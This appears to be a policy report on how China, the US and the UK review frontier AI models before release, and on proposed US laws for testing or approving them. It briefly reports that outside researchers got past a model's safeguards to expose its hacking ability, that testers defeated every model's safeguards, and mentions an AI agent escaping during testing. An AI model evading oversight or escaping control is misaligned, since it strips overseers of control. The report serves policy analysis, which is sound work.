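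## How China, the United States and the United Kingdom review models before release

In China, a company must wait for a government review before opening a chatbot to the public. The EU does not require model providers to wait for one. The Chinese review mostly concerns what the chatbot says. American and British officials test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but companies take part voluntarily and the testers cannot stop a release. However, the US government has used export law to force one company to take its newest models offline three days after their launch in June 2026.

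### China's filing system

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A provider needs a security assessment and a filing if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply that description to nearly any public chatbot. The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider tests its service against the national standard, alone or with a hired assessor, and writes a report.
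2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with its blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules its data labellers follow.
3. Provincial officials review the file and put their own questions to the model through a test account.
4. They pass the file to the national CAC, which does its own review.
5. The CAC issues a filing number, which the provider must display in its product.

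A company that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure and register with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. By November 2025 it counted 611, along with 306 registered products. The CAC has set no public deadline for deciding on a filing, but Chinese law firms commonly tell clients to expect three to six months. Filing works as an approval rather than a notification, because the service stays closed to the public until the company receives its filing number.

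The test numbers first appeared in a technical document in February 2024. They are now part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has applied since November 2025.

| What the provider checks | Minimum test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 randomly chosen items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
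| Questions the service should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is sensible because without it, a provider could pass by making the chatbot refuse every question about politics or history.

The 2,000 questions must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The question bank needs only 20 questions on some of these risks, so a service could answer all 20 badly, lose about one percentage point, and still pass easily. Small samples also let some bad services through. If a service answers 7% of the questions it should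 refuse, it has about a one-in-ten chance of passing a test of 300. The provider also writes the question bank and can tune the service to it, and the main protection against that is the officials' own questions.

China can block the release of a service, but it uses this power mainly to control content. The standard does not require tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or whether people could lose control of it. A framework that Chinese standards officials published in 2024 and updated in 2025 discusses these dangers but is not binding. The Measures exempt services that the public in mainland China cannot use, such as a company's internal tools. Because the Measures regulate services, they do not appear to require a filing from a developer that only publishes a model's parameters for others to download, as many Chinese developers do.

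### The American order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary review that covers only models' hacking ability. It gave federal agencies 60 days to write a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered.

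The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers can choose to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but the developer also can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order* that a test of abilities would differ from the training-compute thresholds the government used before.

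The White House had withdrawn an earlier version of the executive order after technology executives had already gathered for the signing. That draft allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, but this limit applies only to that section. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

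An official confirmed that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August officials discussed it with more than ten companies at the White House. They disclosed the details only to those companies (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest developers because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

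*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House framework exempts open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they are less likely to have new abilities. But a check before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them after release.

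### A staged release of GPT-5.6

Officials began to influence releases before the framework was ready. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies, each approved by the government, received the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

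The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

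Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also described the limited release as voluntary, but made clear that it would have preferred a normal launch. The restriction lasted less than two weeks. The review's main defect for anyone judging it is that the criteria for selecting the first 20 customers are not public, and neither is any reasoned decision to end the restriction.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

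On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

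Commentators soon called this a recall, as in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Legally, it was a licence requirement for exports. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published, and finds its legal basis uncertain for two main reasons:

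- The regulation it cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. The letter covered foreigners from every country.
- Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable user sees the model's answers and never its parameters or code.

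The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, as Anthropic has often warned. But under export rules, the possibility of access to a technology does not count as a release of it. The other provision the department cited, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits the situation better but does not settle whether access is an export. Members of the House wrote in a letter of 18 June that the directive appeared to be a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

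The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. Fable had also written code that exploited a vulnerability in one case, but Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, most of them already public, so outsiders could repeat the test. By contrast, the directive came with no technical finding that anyone could check.

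The order ended in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

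Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains. It gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

The US government helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Those tests did not prevent the dispute, because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could also use such a score in a pre-release review, but it would still have to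 decide what score is too high.

### Is the American review voluntary?

The law firm Spencer Fane argues that the framework is coercive in practice because the government has shown that it will use directives backed by criminal penalties. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, is quoted in the article by 高 as calling the arrangement a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, also warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners.

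Others think the order changes little. Cooper and colleagues point out that it contains no binding commitments, so developers can choose when and how to take part. The order sets no penalty for staying out and no consequence for a bad test result. Leading developers had already promised the Biden administration in 2023 that they would test models before release, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the order.

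The second view describes the order's text accurately, but the first is a better guide to how a large developer is likely to behave. After June 2026, a company that refuses a request has to consider that its model could go offline within hours, even if a court might later find the order unlawful. But the directive also cut off American customers and allied governments that used the models for defence, so officials have reasons not to repeat it. The threat also depends on the judgement of whoever is in office, which makes it a poor substitute for a review with known criteria.

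### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and none of them requires an official's permission for a release. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must do the following:

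- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with a summary of its risk assessment and of any part outside evaluators played;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could be fined for breaking its own framework or lying about its risks, but the law does not set a level of risk above which a model must stay off the market.

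New York came closer to such a rule. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site.

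The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company ignored its own procedures, but it may come months after the model's release.

### Testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

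The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is not a regulator, and it gets access to unreleased models only when developers agree to share them. Levi and colleagues consider its testing role more institutionalised than the American framework, though also voluntary. CAISI, its American counterpart, works in much the same way and has tested models under agreements with developers since 2024.

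The testers usually query the model online and do not receive its parameters. Some developers also supply a version with fewer safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model can do separately from what it refuses to do. No testing period is fixed, so the time available depends largely on the developer's launch plans. In December 2024, the British and American institutes published joint results from testing the abilities of OpenAI's o1 model in hacking, biology and software development. They warned that their time and resources had been limited.

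The British institute gives its findings to the developer and publishes some of them, but does not certify any model as safe. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In their report, published four weeks after the release, the American testers found that publicly known techniques got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes only had to describe this result, whereas an authority with the power to block the release would have had to decide whether it was acceptable.

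Such testing can still make models safer if developers act on the results. By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every one. For two models released six months apart, however, the time its experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The developer's own work may explain much of that improvement, so the comparison doesn't show how much the institute contributed.

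CAISI's results may matter more than the British institute's because other American officials have shown that they will restrict a model. CAISI ran tests before the wider release of GPT-5.6 and before the controls on Fable 5 ended, although it could not itself have ordered or lifted either restriction.

The table compares these reviews with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, using the five decisions that any pre-market review requires.

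| Decision | China | US federal government | California, New York and Illinois | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Generative AI services for the public | Closed models above a secret threshold of hacking ability | Frontier models, with most duties on large developers | Models that developers agree to share | Models presumed or designated to have systemic risk |
| Who assesses? | The provider, then provincial and national officials | Government testers, if the developer agrees | The developer, plus an annual auditor in Illinois from 2028 | The AI Security Institute | The provider, usually with evaluators it selects |
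| What evidence? | Samples of data and answers, with fixed pass marks | Classified hacking tests | The developer's published framework and risk reports | The institute's own tests, only partly published | The provider's tests and risk assessment |
| Who decides on release? | The CAC | The developer, though officials have intervened by request and by export control | The developer | The developer | The provider, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
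| What if there is no decision in time, or the product changes? | The service waits; an important update needs a new assessment | Release can go ahead; any rules on changes are unpublished | No decision is needed; in California a substantial modification needs a new report | Release can go ahead; retesting is by agreement | No decision is needed; the provider must keep its risk assessment up to date |

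## Proposals to make release of frontier models depend on a test or an approval

An American developer can still release a frontier model without any official test, although the events of June 2026 showed that officials may step in. Several proposals would replace this uncertainty with a legal duty. Some would require testing but let the developer decide whether to release the model. Others would forbid release until an authority had approved the model. Most of the bills in Congress would let the developer release a model without approval but allow the government to stop one that poses a grave enough danger.

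### From licensing to compulsory evaluation

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards that included a risk assessment before release and outside scrutiny of the model, and discussed licensing as one way to enforce the standards. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, in which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration. They wanted developers to prove safety at several approval gates during a model's life.

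In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called for a licensing regime under an independent body. Their later, milder bill, introduced on 29 September 2025 according to Captain Compliance's *Congress’s AI Evaluation Act*, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ObjectSecurity explains that nobody could deploy such a model without meeting the programme's obligations, and that the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. That minimum would be a small expense for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day.

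Developers would only have to take part and give the testers what they need, so a model that did badly could still go on sale. The department would also have to send Congress a plan recommending certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. Legislators would know what the tests can measure before they set a pass mark, but nobody could use the programme to stop a dangerous model until Congress acted.

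### An approval procedure that starts before training

In *Certified Safe* (2024), the most detailed design so far, Salvador adapts the FAA's type certification of aircraft to frontier models. Any model whose planned training exceeds a large compute threshold enters the process, which has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and forecasts how its abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and decides whether to authorise the training.
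2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it lists the requirements the model must meet before release. The developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer presents the results, and the regulator verifies them and decides whether the model meets every requirement.
4. If it does, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of release, and instructions for keeping the model safe and secure afterwards.

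A requirement limiting hacking ability might be that the model, with its safeguards on, takes over no more than one of 20 simulated company networks. The deployment card could then limit the model to certain customers or require the developer to monitor its use.

Salvador starts the process before training because a check at release comes too late for some dangers. A thief can steal a model that the developer has not released, and the developer can use it inside the company without telling anyone. Salvador therefore makes security a condition of training. The regulator would also need strong security, because it would hold the secrets of several competing companies. Salvador also recommends better protection for whistleblowers and better ways to track large training runs, which would both help expose a developer that avoids the process.

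The second stage differs substantially from aviation certification, where a manufacturer normally knows most of the rules when it applies. Under Salvador's procedure, a developer would begin a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars before it knew what requirements the finished model had to meet. The regulator could then fit those requirements to the abilities that appear during training.

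Salvador supports the choice of aviation by citing a figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad, so it makes the certification process look more reliable than it was.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) eight days later. Both companies want compulsory outside testing for the most dangerous abilities, but they disagree about who should do the testing and what should happen after a bad result.

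| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models, with thresholds still to be set | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Who tests | CAISI, once it has enough staff and expertise | The developer, plus an independent evaluator; a government agency could later do this work |
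| When | Before public release, within a time limit set by law | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment |
| After a bad result | CAISI recommends changes; the developer decides and publishes the findings and its response | An agency could impose fines, ban further releases or restrict a model already in use, if legislators choose to give it these powers |
| If testers lack time | The developer may release without penalty | Too little time or access for the evaluator counts as a violation |
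| State laws on the same risks | Federal law would override them | They would stay unless the federal law were at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic proposes |

The most important practical difference between the proposals is how they handle the time needed for evaluation. OpenAI's would allow a model to be released if CAISI did not finish its evaluation in time, much as American law treated new chemicals until 2016. Anthropic's would make the developer responsible for giving the evaluator enough time.

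Under Anthropic's proposed framework, a new model could reach the public before any outsider had assessed it. An outside evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be almost six months old, and the framework sets no deadline for finishing that review before a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as extending to a government power to block or deter dangerous deployments, but the framework offers that power as a set of options, and Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with something lighter. Readers often take the proposal to be an approval system, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it with aviation. Just Security quotes his call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party".

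Anthropic deals more carefully with the evaluator's independence. The basic version of its proposal lets the developer pick its own evaluator, but Anthropic also suggests, as a possibility, that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning, assign the best ones to developers at random and pay them from a common fund. A similar combination worked in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

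The framework's financial thresholds exclude small developers. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties if it earned $100 million and spent $800 million on research. Its model could be as dangerous as a covered one. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on abilities may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

Anthropic's proposal would also limit what the agency could do. Under one option, the agency would have to sue before imposing a remedy, with temporary measures available for imminent catastrophic risks. Under another, it could act only on listed violations, not on its own estimate of the danger. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October the company gave lawmakers a draft bill confining government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. That is narrower than the June framework, under which a finding of "significant"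 catastrophic risk could be enough for action.

OpenAI has moved towards stricter rules but has not endorsed a government power to block releases. On 9 September, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would support bills that "materially" raise the safety bar, even if it would have designed them differently. He also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not say whether a government should be able to enforce those standards by blocking a release.

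### What a test can achieve without a power to block

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, tried to work out what Congress would need to build before OpenAI's proposal could work. Khan points out that CAISI cannot block a release and that the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. CAISI's capacity therefore limits how far the requirement binds developers.

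Even a small shortage of testing teams could let a model go on sale untested. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and one CAISI team needs 30 days for each test. Three teams could handle the 30 models if they arrived at regular intervals. But if four arrived in the same week and the deadline was 30 days, one would go on sale untested. Developers tend to release models close together because they are competing, so CAISI would need spare teams that would be idle for part of the year.

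A deadline also gives the developer a reason to delay access. OpenAI would excuse a developer if CAISI was late because of staff, hardware "or other constraints", which could include waiting for a working copy of the model. A drafter could fix this by starting the clock only when CAISI confirmed it had everything it needed, and stopping it whenever the developer failed to answer a question. Frances Kelsey used a similar rule to keep thalidomide off the American market.

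Khan's other main objection is that state rules could disappear before federal ones work. Congress could override state laws in a day, but agreed tests for loss of control or for AI that speeds up its own development would take years to develop. Khan also doubts that the country needs a new industry of private assessors for about five developers, since a government team might be faster and more independent. OpenAI's schedule partly addresses the timing problem by phasing in CAISI's duties as the agency grows, but it would not phase in the override of state law in the same way.

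Even a punctual test has a limited effect if the developer keeps the decision. Let *g* be the profit from each day of sales, *D* the number of days needed to fix a fault, and *R* what the developer expects to lose, in customers and lawsuits, if it releases the model with a published bad result. Releasing the faulty model is more profitable when

*g* × *D* > *R*.

If each day of waiting costs the developer $30 million, it gains $1.2 billion by not waiting 40 days. Publication will change the developer's decision only if large customers or insurers react strongly, or if courts would hold it liable for the harm. OpenAI proposes keeping liability for severe harms, but Khan notes that the company states this only as a principle and leaves others to define a workable standard.

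In July, Lehane (2026) expressed hope in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI would help prevent harm before it occurs. A test alone can prevent harm when the developer did not know about the fault and is willing to fix it. Many developers would be willing, as their voluntary work with the British and American institutes suggests. Preventing harm is harder when the developer already knows about the fault and disagrees about how much it matters.

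A power to block release removes the $1.2 billion temptation, because the developer loses the 40 days anyway. It also encourages the developer to find faults before submitting the model. But a great deal of money then depends on each finding, so the developer will contest the test, the threshold and the tester's competence. Unlike a body that only reports results, a body that can stop a release has to set the threshold for failure in advance and defend it in court.

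Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, shows how common support for compulsory testing has become among large companies. Microsoft wants government testing before release for models at the "true frontier", alongside the developer's own tests and assessments by qualified third parties. It also wants a debate about prohibiting the most dangerous abilities. A legal prohibition would give testers a standard to apply, which neither June proposal provides.

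### The bills in Congress

None of these proposals had become federal law by early December 2026. The table shows the main bills and drafts.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status | Approval needed before release? | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | No published text as of mid-September | Not known | Yes, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court |
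| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan | Introduced in July; Trahan later released a revised version | No | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary in the July version |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outline in November, then a discussion draft | No general requirement in the sponsors' summary | Emergency authority over serious and immediate dangers |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Introduced around the start of December | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval |
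| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Introduced in July | No | Emergency orders by the Department of Homeland Security |

The Senate draft matters because its negotiators include John Thune, who leads the Republican majority; Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for the Commerce Department; and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

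Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it on 23 July, with duties that increase with the developer's size. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, must hire a licensed private assessor to judge whether they have reduced the risks enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

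Under the FRONTIER Act, a bad assessment doesn't stop a release, because the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model only if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The Secretary can act on the risk before anyone is hurt, so these thresholds aren't open to the complaint critics made about Anthropic's October draft, that it let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. A stronger objection is that a model could help with hundreds of smaller attacks, each below both thresholds.

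A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in court. The act would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June directive against Anthropic, though officials could still try to rely on a different ground, such as espionage.

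The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe a broader law that would require safety frameworks, incident reports and an outside check on developers' work. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

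*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would bar the sale of any advanced model without approval. None of the three would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of what California, New York and Illinois require.

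The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Any of the other bills would benefit from the same duty, because an order to stop is useless if the developer has no means of obeying it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles rather than a bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety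 framework* (2026) emphasizes testing by the federal government. Continuous testing would catch a model that becomes more dangerous after release, for instance when someone connects it to new tools, but it needs more staff than a single test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders in September for binding government standards and for more examination of models before developers use them internally, as well as before they sell them. The summer's incidents support the request, because a review triggered only by a public release would not have covered an agent that escaped during testing.

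The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still collecting comments and the MONITOR Act is only days old, so both will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

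### A public agency or an industry body

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an approval process like the FDA's. Another proposal would give the job of approving models to an industry-run regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. FINRA is a private, member-funded body that writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong, so expulsion puts them out of business. An AI version would have a similar power to block releases if the law required developers to belong before releasing a frontier model.

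Such a body could pay engineers what the industry pays, which CAISI would struggle to do. Its weakness is that it would have few members. FINRA spreads its costs over more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending one of them. With five members paying equal shares, each AI developer would supply a fifth of the budget, and two or three could agree to treat each other leniently. OpenAI has offered to build voluntary standards with its competitors now, but Lehane says these would supplement mandatory rules, not replace them.

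### One failed test under four designs

Suppose a very large developer hands over a finished model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. On day 25 the model, with its safeguards on, takes control of 6 of 20 simulated company networks, although the test plan allowed only one. The developer can build a better filter in 40 days, so it will be ready on day 65.

Suppose a law based on OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI 30 days to evaluate the model. CAISI reports the result and recommends the filter. The developer can still release the model on day 30 if it publishes the findings and explains its decision. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated models, but they could still buy this one because it has been evaluated. To prevent this, Congress would have to require a good result as well as a completed test.

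Under Anthropic's framework, the failed test counts as a violation only if the evaluator concludes that the model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards. The words "as deployed" suggest that the developer could release on day 30 and face the consequences afterwards. If legislators had chosen the strongest options, the agency could then fine the developer, forbid its next releases and, in an extreme case, restrict this model. If they had chosen enforcement through the courts, the agency would have to sue first. The framework doesn't require the developer to wait for the filter, though the prospect of losing its next release might well persuade it to.

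Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the outcome depends on whether the assessor considers the risk imminent. If so, the assessor must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by day 28. A provisional order on day 29 would last until day 74, long enough for the developer to finish the filter. But six broken test networks do not show that the model could cause $1 billion of damage in one incident, or that it gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. If the assessor considers the risk serious but not imminent, it has no duty to refer the case, and the model can go on sale on day 30.

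Under Salvador's approval procedure, the model gets no deployment card because it has missed a requirement. The planned date has no legal effect. The developer finishes the filter on day 65 and repeats the test. If the test takes ten days and the model passes, it could be released on day 75. The MONITOR Act would also keep the model off the market until it had approval.

| Design | Can the faulty model go on sale on day 30? | What if the test is unfinished on day 30? |
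|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, with the findings published | Release without penalty |
| Anthropic's framework, with agency review | Probably, but the agency can act afterwards | Release is possible, but the agency can treat a rushed evaluation as a violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order | Release, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
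| Salvador's approval procedure | No | The model waits |

A legislator could borrow from two of the designs to stop this model without requiring approval for every release. The law could list a few tests in advance and treat a failure as sufficient ground for a 45-day order. The Secretary would not have to argue that the danger was imminent, and a model that passed could go on sale without approval.

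## Could an approval decision on a general-purpose model be sound?

A test can justify keeping a model off the market only if its result reflects what the model would do in use. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who led the Harvard study of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They find that frontier AI fits it poorly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. Risks can also spread from one system to others, and several companies often share the work of training, adapting and running a system. They still think approval could become workable as tests improve and governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation.

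### A product without a purpose

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so an authority can't weigh a known benefit against the risks, as it can for a drug. An average score across all uses would mean little, and no authority can add up the benefits of uses that nobody has invented yet.

The best reply is to leave ordinary uses to the laws that govern them and test the model only for a short list of severe dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already works this way. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists its main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people.

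An authority could then decide in two steps. It would first test the model with its safeguards removed. If the model can't help anyone grow a dangerous virus, that finding holds even if a criminal steals the model or gets past its filters. If it can help, approval has to rest on the safeguards, which are much harder to test. Some leading models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, can already help with hacking, so approving them for that risk would depend on their safeguards.

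A review that tests for a short list of dangers can miss any that are not on the list. *Certified Safe*, which adapts aircraft certification to AI, treats writing a sufficiently complete list as one of the main unsolved problems. Aviation authorities write special conditions for new aircraft features, but they can do so only after someone notices the feature. An AI authority could reserve part of each review for open-ended exploration and state on the certificate which dangers it tested for. The certificate would then be a finding about those dangers, and buyers would have less reason to read it as a general guarantee.

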